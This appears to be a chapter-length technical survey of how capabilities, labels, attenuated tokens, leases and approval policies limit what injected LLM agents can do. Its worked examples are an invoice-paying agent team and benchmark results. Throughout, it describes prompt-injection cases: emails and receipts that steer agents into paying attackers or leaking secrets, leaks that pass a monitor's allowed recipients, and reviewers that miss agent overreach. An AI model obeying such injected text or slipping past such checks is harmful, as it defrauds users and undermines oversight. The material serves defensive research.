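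In a team, messages must also carry labels. If the coordinator reads the reader's report, the coordinator's context becomes untrusted, and so do its instructions to the payer. The runtime would then refuse the payment even if the account number is correct. To avoid this, the coordinator could instruct the payer before reading the report, or the runtime could deliver the report as a hidden variable. The payer would receive the amount in a variable too.

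Integrity labels also close a gap in ScopeGate, which would approve a false account number if another agent had copied it from an email into the supplier records. Under Biba's rule against writing up, an agent that has read a stranger's email cannot change trusted records. But suppliers sometimes change banks and usually announce it by email, so someone at the company would have to verify the new number, for example by calling the supplier on a known phone number, and enter it by hand.

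## Capabilities: permissions passed from one agent to another as tokens

Labels restrict where data may go, but they don't give agents permission to act. The coordinator in the invoice system still needs to let the payer make one payment and no others. Capability-based access control does this with capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that one agent can pass to another.

### How a program gets a capability

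The idea goes back to a 1966 design from MIT for computers that ran several users' programs at once. Each computation had a list of capabilities. Each entry pointed to one object, such as a block of memory, and specified what the computation could do with it, such as read or execute it. A program referred to an object by its entry number, so it couldn't refer to anything that wasn't on the list.

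Later systems treated every component of a program as an object that can hold capabilities and receive messages. In this object-capability model, a component *A* can get a capability for *B* in only four ways:

- Initial conditions: *A* already has the capability when the system starts.
- Parenthood: *A* creates *B* and thereby gets the first capability for it.
- Endowment: the component that creates *A* gives it some of its own capabilities, including one for *B*.
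- Introduction: a component that has capabilities for both *A* and *B* sends *A* the one for *B*.

In the invoice system, the runtime would start with a capability for the payment service. When it creates the payer, it could give the payer a capability to make one payment. The reader gets no such capability and cannot get one by learning the payment tool's name or by reading an email that mentions the tool.

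Unix file descriptors work in a similar way. When a program opens a file, the kernel checks the user's permissions and returns a small number that refers to an entry in a table the kernel keeps for that program. The program then uses this number to read or write the file. It can also send the descriptor to a second program, which can use the open file even if the second program had no permission to open it.

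*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls file descriptors nearly equivalent to object capabilities. One difference is that an access control list governs the channel through which programs send descriptors. An ordinary Unix program also has its user's ambient authority. A program that enters capability mode in Capsicum, a part of FreeBSD, loses that authority and can use only the descriptors it already has or later receives.

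Capability systems and access control list systems have different rules for changing the access matrix, so Miller and colleagues reject the common view that they are just two ways to store it. An access control list is hard to keep up to date when subjects constantly appear and disappear, so in practice the lists name user accounts instead of individual running programs. In a capability system, whoever starts a program gives it the capabilities it needs. This suits agent systems, which may start many sub-agents that each exist for a few minutes.

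### Using the right token for the right purpose

Capabilities solve the problem in Hardy's compiler example because the customer passes the output file together with the right to write to it. The customer has no capability for the billing file, so it cannot pass one to the compiler. The compiler has its own capability for the statistics file. Unix users do something similar when they redirect a program's output to a file. The shell opens the file with the user's permissions, and the program receives only the file descriptor.

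This protection disappears if part of the request is still a plain name. If the payer has a capability for `pay`, and `pay` accepts any account number, an attacker can supply the number, just as Tymshare's customer supplied the name of the billing file. To prevent this, the capability has to specify the account.

Even with well-designed capabilities, a program can use the wrong one. Miller and colleagues say the compiler is safe as long as it uses each capability for its intended purpose. A program that tries all its capabilities until one works could still become a confused deputy.

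Unlike the compiler, a language model chooses which capability to use each time it makes a call, after reading text that may come from an attacker. If the payer has one capability to pay supplier 17 and another to pay supplier 23, a persuasive email could get it to pay the wrong one, but it couldn't pay anyone else. Capabilities limit how much harm a manipulated model can do, but they don't control which of them the model uses. The safest arrangement is to give the payer only the capability for supplier 17 and start a separate agent for supplier 23's invoice.

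### Two old objections

Capabilities had a reputation for being impossible to confine or revoke. Boebert made an influential argument about confinement in 1984. He imagined a system with two security levels, with Alice at the lower level and Bob at the higher one. Under the Bell-LaPadula rules, Bob may read the lower level's memory but must not write to it. Alice has a capability to write to that memory and stores a copy of the capability there. Bob reads the copy and can now write secrets into the lower level.

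Miller and colleagues reply that this attack works only if programs can send capabilities wherever they can send data. Most capability systems control the two separately, so Bob's permission to read data from the lower level doesn't let him read capabilities from it. In an object-capability system, Alice also needs a capability for Bob before she can send him anything. A designer can therefore confine a group of programs by making sure no capability connects it to the outside.

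The objection about revocation is that nobody can take a capability away from its holder. Miller and colleagues accept this but show how to make the capability useless. If Alice wants to give Bob temporary access to Carol, she creates a small program that forwards messages to Carol and gives Bob a capability for the forwarder. To end Bob's access, she tells the forwarder to stop. If Bob has passed his capability to Ted, Ted loses access too.

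Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, explain why researchers had "proven" that capability systems could not do these things. The proofs covered only which subject had access to which object, and left out the behaviour of the programs in between, such as the forwarder.

In a mailing-list post about *Capability Myths Demolished*, Peter Gutmann (2015), a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, objected that anyone can demolish a myth with carefully chosen examples and theoretical solutions that need not work in practice. In the paper, Miller and colleagues do name operating systems that used capabilities to confine programs, including KeyKOS and EROS, so the solutions are not purely theoretical. But these systems never came into wide use, and their existence doesn't show that ordinary developers would find capabilities convenient.

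### Keeping tokens out of the model's context

Boebert's argument applies again if an agent's tokens are text. A model can copy any string in its context into an email, a file or a report to another agent. If the string is a bearer token, which works for anyone who has it, every reader gains the permission. Miller and colleagues agree with Boebert about systems that cannot distinguish sending a capability from sending data. The runtime should therefore store the tokens itself and let the model refer to them only indirectly.

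Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, apply this to passwords and access keys, which many agents can read from files or settings. A broker, which is a trusted program separate from the agent, keeps the keys and makes requests on the agent's behalf:

1. The agent opens a session with the broker, which uses the operating system to identify the program at the other end.
2. The agent asks for a capability, such as permission to send one kind of request to one address.
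3. If the policy allows it, the broker returns a handle, an identifier that works only in this session.
4. The agent submits a request together with the handle.
5. The broker checks the destination, size and format of the request, adds the secret key and sends it. It removes any credentials from the response before the agent sees it.

Jin and colleagues tested whether prompts could get an agent to reveal a key for a web service. Two systems that gave the key directly to the agent leaked it in every trial, while CapSeal never did. In the other security tests, none of the three systems leaked a key for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines, or used a credential for an unauthorised destination or command. The results support keeping keys away from the agent, but don't show whether CapSeal's limits on each request add protection. The broker also can't protect keys from an attacker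 with administrator rights on the same machine, who could read them from the broker's memory.

Agent libOS, Zhang's agent runtime, records each capability's resource, permitted operations, issuer and holder, and may also record an expiry time and a number of uses. Zhang assumes that an attacker may know the names of tools, files and services, but knowing a name is not enough to use them because the runtime checks whether the calling agent has the necessary capability.

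Zhang designed Agent libOS for agents that change after deployment, for example by loading new skills or writing their own tools. These changes may expand the list of actions the model can request, but not its permissions over existing resources. An agent with a new tool for sending files still cannot send them to a destination for which it has no capability. A person's approval cannot replace a missing capability.

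In a test of 33 tasks, Zhang examined 119 cases for unauthorised effects and 119 for wrongful refusals, and found none of either. Twelve workflow runs with a real model were also safe and successful. Zhang presents the real-model results as describing one configuration, since twelve runs are too few to establish how often the system would fail elsewhere.

### Checking capabilities before a program runs

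Some agents write short programs that combine several tool calls. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a compiler to check such programs before they run. The agent writes in a restricted form of the programming language Scala, in which capabilities are ordinary variables. The type of each value records which capabilities the value can use, and the compiler rejects any program that uses a capability it was not given.

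The same check protects secrets. When a program reads a confidential file, it receives the contents in a sealed container. It can process them only with a function that has no capabilities, so the function cannot write to a file or contact the network. For example, an agent could have a trusted local model summarise a confidential contract. The summary would stay sealed, so the user could read it but the agent's cloud-based model could not.

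Odersky and colleagues ran 131 trials with each of two models. In 120 of them, an ordinary task exposed the model to injected text meant to extract secrets, and in the other 11 the user asked for secrets directly or under a false pretext. Neither model disclosed any secrets when the containers were in use. Without them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed secrets in two trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. Both models also completed more tasks with the containers than without them.

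Writing Scala did not hinder the agents much either. On simulated customer service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with Scala than with ordinary tool calls. On a benchmark of real software problems, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with Scala and 43.3% with ordinary tool calls.

The compiler checks what a program can access but not whether the program does the right thing, so an agent with permission to write a summary can still write a false one. The guarantee also doesn't cover external commands, which run outside the restricted language, or information leaked through timing.

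In *LACUNA* (2026), which builds on this work, the agent's only permissions are the capabilities available at the point where its code will run. The compiler rejects model-written code that returns a file reader for later use, because the reader would remain usable outside the block of code that granted access to the file.

Odersky and colleagues say that an agent could give a sub-agent some of its capabilities, and the compiler would then reject any code from the sub-agent that went beyond them. They have not yet tested this with a team of agents.

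### Passing on a narrower token

Attenuation means passing on a permission in narrower form. There are two common ways to do it. With some signed tokens, the holder can add conditions that nobody can later remove. Other tokens, including many used by online services, are random strings that contain no readable conditions. *Comparing capability systems* (Karp and Miller, 2026) discusses this second kind, which the holder attenuates by exchanging the token with the issuer for a narrower one.

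AgentCap (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) uses signed tokens. A policy engine, which is ordinary software, issues the first token, and an agent can then delegate it to another agent in the same session. A gateway checks the token before each tool call.

The token records an action, a resource, a number of permitted calls and an expiry time. It also records:

- the agent and the session it belongs to
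- the purpose the agent declared, which must be on the policy's list
- the agent's trust score, which falls after refusals and other anomalies
- other permissions that the agent must already have, or must not have at the same time
- the time of issue, an identifier and a reference to the audit log.

A delegated token also states how many more times agents may pass it on. Let *a* be the action, *r* the resource, *b* the number of calls, *e* the expiry time and *d* the number of further delegations. A child token, marked with a prime, is valid only if

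*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e* and *d*′ < *d*.

Because *d* falls with every delegation, no chain can continue forever. In the invoice example, suppose the user makes the request at 10:00 and the coordinator gives the payer one hour to carry it out.

| Field | Coordinator's token | Payer's token |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Pay | Pay |
| Resource | Supplier 17's account, at most 500 euros | Supplier 17's account, at most 500 euros |
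| Calls | 1 | 1 |
| Expiry | 17:00 | 11:00 |
| Further delegations | 1 | 0 |

The payer can make one payment to supplier 17 before 11:00. It cannot change the account, extend the deadline or give the token to the reader. If the reader sends the payer an attacker's account number, the token still allows payment only to supplier 17's account.

The first token has to specify the supplier and the amount, because AgentCap doesn't let an agent narrow a token's action or resource. A coordinator with a token for all suppliers could only pass on a token for all suppliers. AgentCap's policy language also has no field for a sum of money, so a developer would have to define "supplier 17, at most 500 euros" as a resource and make the payment tool enforce it.

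The coordinator also has to hold a payment token to delegate it, although its own work never involves paying anyone. A manipulated coordinator could use the token, but only to pay supplier 17. The policy engine could prevent this by issuing the token directly to the payer.

Another weakness is that the rule compares each child only with its parent, so by itself it would let the coordinator give two payers a token for one payment each. To prevent a double payment, the gateway would have to count all the descendants' calls together.

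When the payer uses its token, the gateway checks every link in the chain back to the policy engine. Each delegating agent must have signed its delegation, no link may grant more permissions than the one before it, and no link may have been revoked. A chain of three delegations took about 0.15 milliseconds to check. Each token is bound to one agent and one session, so another agent cannot use a stolen copy.

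AgentCap also checks where certain arguments came from. Its example policy for a bank allows one transfer within 30 seconds and requires this check for the recipient's account number. If the number appears only in untrusted text, such as an email, the policy engine does not issue a token.

On AgentDojo, AgentCap reduced the share of successful attacks from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. It also reduced the share of tasks the agents completed when there was no attack, by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. The attacks that still worked on GPT-4o, on AgentDojo and a second benchmark, either targeted only the agent's written answer or exploited gaps in the policy, such as an argument that nobody had marked for protection.

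Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote each policy in advance from the benchmark's tools and user tasks, and did not change it during the tests. A company would rarely know its agents' future tasks in such detail, so its policies would probably block more legitimate work. These benchmarks also tested agents working alone. The evidence on delegation comes from smaller scenarios, in which AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen a delegated permission or reuse it in an unrelated session.

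### Narrowing the purpose, the data and the recipient

*DelegateGuard* lets agents narrow a grant by more than the number of calls and the time. Each grant specifies a holder, a purpose, the data labels and operations allowed, the permitted recipients and how many more times agents may delegate it. A child grant may remove items from any of these sets but never add one. Revoking a grant revokes all its descendants, so a sub-agent that resumes after the user cancels a task can no longer act.

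For example, an agent that summarises a confidential contract might be allowed to send data to the user and to an internal system. It delegates the formatting to a worker that may send data only to the user. If the worker follows hidden instructions in the contract and tries to send the restrictive clauses to an outside address, the monitor blocks it. The monitor also blocks the first agent from adding that address when it creates the worker's grant.

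The researchers built 45 attacks from five office workflows, such as scheduling meetings and reviewing code. Two small open models tried to carry out the attacker's instruction in 42 and 44 of the 45 cases, and DelegateGuard blocked every attempt. The blocking result mostly confirms that DelegateGuard follows its rules, because each attack needed a permission that the grant did not include.

In longer conversations, where the model saw the reason for each refusal and could try again, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked workflows without a defence and in nine with DelegateGuard. All the legitimate tasks succeeded. All nine leaks with DelegateGuard were in the code review workflow, where the agent had to post its comments publicly.

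The researchers also wrote 26 attacks for an opponent who knows the rules, most of which stayed within the agent's permissions. Three of the attacks leaked data under DelegateGuard, again through the public comments. A simple list of allowed recipients did equally well on this test. But DelegateGuard blocked ten further cases that the list permitted, in which an agent tried either to act after the user had cancelled the task or to send the wrong data to an allowed recipient.

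These results depend on the first grant being correct. When the researchers added one unnecessary outside address to it, as a developer might for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. Attenuation prevents sub-agents from adding permissions, but it cannot detect that the first grant was too broad.

### When the recipient is allowed but the message is not

The leaks through public comments illustrate a general limit, which the *DelegateGuard* paper proves. Suppose a monitor's decision depends only on the holder *h*, purpose *p*, labels *L*, operation *o*, recipient *s* and chain of capabilities *c*. It can then be written as a function

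*f*(*h*, *p*, *L*, *o*, *s*, *c*).

Let *m* be a harmless message that the monitor allows, and *m*′ a message that contains a secret but has the same values for all six inputs. The function doesn't depend on a message's content or length, so it gives the same answer for both, and the monitor allows *m*′. Anyone who can observe the recipient's messages can then read the secret.

In the invoice system, the messenger has to email a confirmation to supplier 17. A capability can limit the messenger to one email to that address, but a manipulated messenger could include the company's bank balance in that email. Restricting the recipient further would not help, because supplier 17 is the correct recipient.

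The proof assumes that the secret message can have the same labels as the harmless one. In the tests with a more capable opponent, the agent declared the labels itself and could leave them out. If the runtime assigned the labels, as in FIDES, it could mark the bank balance as private and refuse to send it to a supplier. The limit would still apply to secrets with the same label as data the agent is supposed to send.

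Checking message content is another option, but it can block too much. A monitor that blocked every message containing a known secret stopped all the leaks among the 26 attacks. It also blocked four of five legitimate messages, because they had to contain the protected data. For a routine message such as the payment confirmation, the runtime could use a fixed template and let the messenger fill in only the invoice number and amount.

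### Delegation in current agent systems

Popular agent toolkits provide little of this. Dantuluri and Sundi checked four systems against eight requirements for safe delegation. These require, for example, that every permission can be traced to a person, that each delegation can only narrow it, that a stolen token is useless to the thief, and that software outside the model makes the access decision. By default, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight. The Model Context Protocol fully met one, short-lived credentials, and partly met five.

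Even the Model Context Protocol's partial protection is often missing. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live servers that offer tools through the protocol, in which over 40% exposed tools without authentication.

The necessary techniques already exist separately. The token formats macaroons and Biscuit let a holder add restrictions but not remove them. SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs, can provide the identity a token is bound to. Dantuluri and Sundi examined nine such standards and found that none met all eight requirements, and that no standard combined these techniques for delegation between agents.

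One broker exchanges an agent's token each time the agent delegates, issuing a new one that is narrower, short-lived and bound to the receiving agent's identity. In 2,000 simulated cases with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could carry out an average of 1.5 actions with the broker, compared with all 8,100 when the agents shared one unrestricted credential.

The figure of 1.5 reflects how narrow the simulated tasks were. A real sub-agent may need much broader permissions, and someone has to decide which ones to grant. The broker rejected all 200,000 forged tokens, but it accepted a stolen token from a thief who could impersonate the victim's program. Dantuluri and Sundi have not yet connected the broker to any of the toolkits or tested it with a live model.

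## How permissions should change during a long task

The payer's token in the AgentCap example allowed one payment before 11:00. If the payer makes that payment at 10:05, the token has no calls left. The reader's permission to call `read_inbox` has no such limit. Once the reader has found the invoice, it no longer needs the mailbox, but it can keep opening emails for as long as it runs, and any of them could contain an injection. This matters little in a four-step job, but some agents now work for hours at a time or stay with one project for weeks, and they collect permissions along the way.

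### Width, start and end

Someone has to choose what each permission covers, when it starts and when it ends. "Payments to supplier 17, up to 500 euros" specifies only what the permission covers. The payer could receive it when the user makes the request or only after the reader has reported, and could lose it after the payment, at the end of the task or never. These choices are independent, so a system such as MiniScope can compute exactly the permissions a plan needs and still grant them too early and keep them too long.

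In security, privilege creep means keeping permissions that are no longer needed, as when an employee changes departments but can still open the old department's files. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to agents, where it means that a permission stays usable after the last step that justified it.

The idea of tying permissions to steps comes from office workflows. In an access matrix, a permission stays in its cell until somebody removes it. Thomas and Sandhu (1997), in *Task-Based Authorization Controls*, proposed that the system activate a permission when the workflow reaches the step that needs it, count its uses, and deactivate it afterwards. Most systems decide whether to allow access only once, before it begins. Under the usage control model that Park and Sandhu (2004) proposed in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, the system can keep checking while access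 continues and withdraw access if conditions change.

An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so the runtime has to infer when the agent has finished with a permission, unlike in an office workflow, where the steps are fixed and the system can detect when each one ends.

### Counting unneeded permissions

Yu and colleagues measure exposure by counting, at every step, the permissions that the agent could use but does not need for that step. If *A*ₜ is the set it could use at step *t* and *P*ₜ the set the step needs, the exposure of a task with *T* steps is

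|*A*₁ \ *P*₁| + |*A*₂ \ *P*₂| + … + |*A*_T \ *P*_T|.

We can treat the invoice task as four steps that need one permission each, and count the permissions the team holds as a whole. The runtime could grant all four at the start, grant each one when a step needs it and then leave it in place, or lease each one for its step, meaning that the permission expires automatically.

| Step | Permission needed | All granted at the start | Added as needed and kept | Leased for the step |
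|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_inbox` | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | `read_suppliers` | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | `pay` | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | `send_mail` | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | | 12 | 6 | 0 |

Granting each permission only when a step needs it halves the total from 12 units to 6, but does not reduce privilege creep. Stale exposure counts permissions that an earlier step needed but the current and later steps do not. It is 0, 1, 2 and 3 units at the four steps, or 6 in total, whether the runtime grants everything at the start or adds permissions one by one. Granting everything at the start adds another 6 units because the team holds permissions before any step needs them. An attacker who takes over the team at step 4 gets the same four permissions under either policy, and all four remain usable after the task ends.

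If a task has *n* steps and each needs a new permission, granting every permission at the start and keeping it until the end produces *n*(*n* − 1) instances of an agent holding a permission during a step that doesn't need it. Granting each permission only when its step begins, but never revoking it, produces *n*(*n* − 1)/2. For 100 steps, the totals are 9,900 and 4,950. Real tasks return to the same tools, so their exposure would grow more slowly, but permissions that never end still create the most exposure in long tasks. Splitting the permissions among four agents, as in the access matrix, limits which agent can misuse each one, but not how long it can do so.

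Yu and colleagues replayed 12 invented workflows of four to seven steps, covering file storage, communication and cloud administration. They compared the same three policies with full access, which gives the agent every permission in its area of work.

| Policy | Mean exposure | Stale part | Permissions left after the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 117.33 | 13 | 22.33 |
| All granted at the start | 26 | 13 | 5.5 |
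| Added as needed and kept | 13 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Leased for the step | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are calculated from the policies, not measured from agents' behaviour. Limiting an agent's permissions to those its task needs removes most of the exposure here, but it does not reduce the exposure from stale permissions.

Stale permissions mattered in a small test with a real model, Qwen2 7B. The model had to read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. In 12 of the 24 runs, it then received a delivery receipt that contained an instruction to send a second message to an outside address, and it tried to do so every time. The second message went out in all nine attacked runs under policies that keep permissions, and in none of the three with leases. The model completed its assigned task in all 24 runs.

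The test covers one model and one task, and the repeated runs produced identical sequences of actions. More importantly, Yu and colleagues told the lease policy which permission each step needed, and they present its result as an upper bound on what leases could achieve. None of the 12 replayed workflows needed the same permission twice, so a lease could never end too early. A real runtime would have to predict these needs, and some of its predictions would block legitimate work.

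### Approvals that outlast their task

Users add to the problem when they approve an action and tell the agent not to ask again. The permission can then stay usable after the task that justified it has ended, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call residual authority in *When Consent Outlives Context*. They examined the source code of eight coding agents to find out what each one stores.

| Agent | What it stores | What a later action has to match |
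|---|---|---|
| Codex | Rule that allows an action | The opening words of the command |
| Gemini CLI | Rule that allows an action | The command's name |
| Goose | Rule that allows an action | The tool's name |
| OpenCode | Rule that allows an action | The exact command |
| Cline | Setting | The kind of action |
| Continue | Setting | The tool's policy |
| OpenHands | Permission for one conversation | – |
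| Aider | Rule that refuses an action | The same question |

An agent can store a broader permission than the user approved. If a user lets Gemini CLI run `chmod 644 note.txt`, which changes who can access one file, the stored rule covers `chmod` with any arguments. Codex keeps more of the command, but its rule omits the task, the project and the reason for the approval, so it also applies in other projects. OpenCode limits its rules to one project.

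Zhang and colleagues then measured how fast reusable permission builds up. They took the approvals from a series of ordinary command-line tasks and calculated what share of later actions that would normally need approval could run without it. For Goose, the share was 100% after a single task. For Gemini CLI, it was 12% after one task, 44% after two and 84% after 64. Codex and OpenCode reached only 12% and 11% after 64 tasks.

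One experiment tested how earlier approvals affect prompt injection, using 508 cases from AgentDojo and six models. Without earlier approvals, no attack succeeded, because every harmful action stopped at an approval request. After 64 ordinary tasks, with approval rules that matched only the tool's name, attacks succeeded in 35.1% of cases with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 27.9% with GPT-4.1, 23.7% with Qwen3-14B and 11.4% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The rate stayed at or near zero for Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5 because they rarely attempted the harmful action. A longer history of approvals did not generally make models attempt harmful actions more often, but after 64 tasks at least 98% of those attempts ran without an approval request.

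Requiring a later action to involve exactly the same recipient, file or account as the approved one cut the success rate among the four affected models to between 1.2% and 3.9%. Some harmful actions still succeeded because such rules don't check an action's purpose. For example, if a user lets an agent email the company's accountant about a tax form, the same rule allows a later email that sends the accountant something confidential. Discarding approvals at the end of each task cut the success rate to zero for every model, but this result was inevitable because the harmful action was never part of the current task.

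Zhang and colleagues also tested Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose directly on 55 cases in which an approved command stayed the same but a change around it made running it harmful. Stored approvals raised the attack success rate by 24.9 percentage points on average, with the largest effect in Goose and the smallest in Codex. The researchers selected cases in which such a change was possible, so the figure doesn't measure how often everyday work is at risk.

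The AgentDojo comparison also assumes that an approval request always stops an attack. According to Anthropic's data, this overestimates how reliably people stop attacks when asked for approval.

### Ending a permission by time, by use or by event

An expiry time is the simplest remedy, since it requires no judgement about what the agent is doing, but somebody has to guess how long the work will take. If the payment service is down for ten minutes, a five-minute permission expires before the payer can try again. A one-day permission would last through the outage, but the payer could still make payments long after it had finished its work.

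Clock time is also a poor measure of how much an agent can do, because an agent can make many calls in a minute. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) describes a formal method that limits the number of unauthorised operations before a revocation takes effect, so the guarantee does not depend on the agent's speed. It also describes a protocol in which a sub-agent's permissions lapse within a fixed period unless its parent keeps signalling that it is still running. Of the 435 works surveyed in the paper on agents with lasting memory and state, 72 deal with authority, and Ding and colleagues consider the revocation of delegated permissions largely unexplored.

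Limiting the payer's permission by number of uses works better than limiting it by time, because the payer needs to make only one payment, whether at 10:05 or 10:50. A use limit is harder to set for the reader, because nobody knows in advance how many emails it will have to open to find the invoice.

A runtime can also end a permission when the work that justified it is done. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a system that does this for coding agents. Before the task starts, somebody writes a contract that lists the permissions the agent begins with, those it may request later, and the events that end them. In the invoice system, the contract could let the payer request `pay` after the reader has reported, and end the permission when the payment service confirms a transfer. The payer could not keep the permission by claiming that the job was unfinished, because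 PORTICO accepts only events from trusted sources, such as the result of a test that it ran itself.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never revoked them. In ten runs, both versions completed the task. When the agent then tried to reuse a permission whose purpose had ended, the version without revocation allowed it every time, and PORTICO never did.

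This result mostly confirms that the software works as designed, but the effect on task completion is more informative. Several models attempted each of 14 tasks in real code projects, for a total of 42 combinations. The version without revocation completed all 42, and PORTICO completed 31. Santos-Grueiro attributes the gap to contracts that ended a permission too early or provided no way to get it back, and to models that did not ask for it again. Losing about a quarter of the work is a serious drawback for many companies, although better contracts would presumably reduce the loss.

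The consequences of ending a permission too early or too late can differ between permissions. If the payer loses `pay` too soon, somebody has to approve a new request, but if it keeps `pay` too long, the company may lose money. It makes sense to end `pay` after one transfer and let the payer keep `read_suppliers` until the task is finished.

Revoking a permission immediately still leaves gaps. The agent keeps what it has already read, so any label that marks its context as untrusted or secret has to last longer than the permission. A call may also pass the check just before the permission ends and take effect just after. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires the monitor either to process such events in order or to check the permission again immediately before the call takes effect.

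A second check helps only if it covers the right facts. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) reports a case in which a system checked that a permit had not been revoked, then applied it to version 8 of a support ticket, although the permit was for version 7. In the invoice system, a user might read supplier 17's record and approve a payment, and somebody might then change the account number in the record before the transfer. The approval would still be valid, but the payment would go to an account the user never saw.

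### Asking again when something changes

Expiry and revocation assume that the agent and its surroundings stay the same while a permission lasts. Zhang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* that long-running agents often change during that time by storing new memories, loading skills, starting sub-agents or switching to another model. The user approved the earlier version and has never evaluated the one that now holds the permission. In Gray Swan's unfiltered test of Claude Fable 5.1, for example, attacks succeeded only while an older model was answering.

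Under Zhang and Zhang's proposal, each grant lists the changes under which it remains valid. Any other change suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if the agent's permissions cover that action. Some relevant changes don't alter the agent itself. When a coding agent moves from testing a program to publishing it, its model, memory and tools stay the same, but mistakes now have consequences outside the user's machine. A weaker sandbox or approval policy also matters, because the user might not have granted the permission without the original protections.

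It is hard to decide which changes should require a new approval. If a runtime computed a fingerprint of the agent's entire state and asked again whenever it changed, every harmless note in the agent's memory would cause an interruption. Checking only the list of tools would cause few interruptions but miss the switch to an older model. Zhang and Zhang offer a formal argument but no measurements, so it is unknown how often a sensible list of changes to check for would suspend an agent unnecessarily. Zhang, Wang and colleagues likewise want agents to store the facts that made an approval reasonable and ask again when those facts change, but they don't specify which facts to store for each kind of tool.

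Users who are asked more often may tire of the requests and grant broad, lasting approvals, which would bring back the original problem.

### Making permissions cost something

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes giving agents a reason to return permissions on their own. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and can lease more, within limits set by its owner, but each minute it holds them uses part of a budget. The agent's model is given the rates at which permissions use the budget before it chooses an action. When the budget runs out, the agent loses everything except its starting permissions.

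A 2004 report for the US intelligence community suggested charging staff risk tokens for each document they opened, and later designs gave employees budgets for exceptional access. Designers worried that employees would find the constant calculation a burden or would spend whatever was left before the budget reset. A model can compare charges at every step without that burden, but the threat of an audit does not deter it as it might an employee, so the runtime has to enforce the budget.

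In the illustrative version, permission to read something has a power of 1, permission to write 3 and permission to administer 9. A multiplier rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination: contact with untrusted input, sensitive data, and a channel to the outside or a way to change things. With one of these three properties the multiplier is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The runtime refuses the third at any price. The cost per minute is

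*s* × (*h*₁*w*₁ + *h*₂*w*₂ + …),

where *s* is the multiplier, *w* is the power of each leased permission, and *h* starts at 1 and grows if the agent has recently made many requests.

Parkinson and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to repair a public software project and has already read public bug reports, which are untrusted input. Leasing read access to the code costs 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Adding write access introduces a second property, which raises the cost to 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, or about 14 with the surcharge for repeated requests. An agent that reads for six minutes, writes for six and then returns both permissions uses 93 units. An agent that leases both for 20 minutes at the start uses 240.

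This has not been tested experimentally. The numbers come from a short simulation of a cost-conscious agent, and it is unknown whether real models would respond to prices at all. The models do have room to improve. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 models in 544 scenarios, in which six chose a tool with more privilege than necessary over 30% of the time.

The proposal would be awkward for the invoice system. The mailbox contains both untrusted input and private correspondence, so opening it gives the session two of the three properties. `pay` would add the third, so the runtime would refuse it even if budget remained. The session keeps its properties after a permission ends, and sub-agents inherit them, so giving the job to a separate payer would not help. The owner would have to approve an exception for each payment, or a trusted program would have to extract the amount and pass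 it to a new session.

That refusal is also the strongest protection in the design. In a second example, an injected agent leases access to one private project after another and then tries to publish the contents. The rule against the forbidden combination stops the publication. The budget only limits how many private projects the agent can lease and for how long, and an agent can leak what it reads within seconds. An attacker could also use up the budget on purpose to halt the agent's legitimate work.

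### Who answers the requests

Nearly every remedy produces more approval requests, whether a lease expires too soon, the context changes or the budget runs out. Vendors' data suggest that people answer these requests badly.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission requests from its coding agent. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high rate alone is not alarming. But Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one permission request partway through with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

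Users also avoid permission requests. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that allows shell commands. Nearly all of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything, for example by allowing any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic addresses this with automatic permission review, in which a second model decides instead of the user. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same experiment, and its performance did not decline in longer sessions. Users do seem to pay attention to plans, since they reject 39% of those Claude presents. This suggests reserving human approval for a few larger decisions, such as the limits for a whole task.

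Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, and the testers had no projects of their own at stake. The fall in attention over a session is still plausible, and it matters for long tasks. Trajectory Labs, an independent firm that Anthropic commissioned, found that OpenAI's automatic reviewer also reduced the success rate of prompt injections against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%.

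Automatic reviewers can mistake a user's approval of one action for consent to a similar action later in the session, an error that closely resembles residual authority. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the reviewer in an earlier version of auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. Approvals therefore still need to end when a model replaces the user as reviewer.

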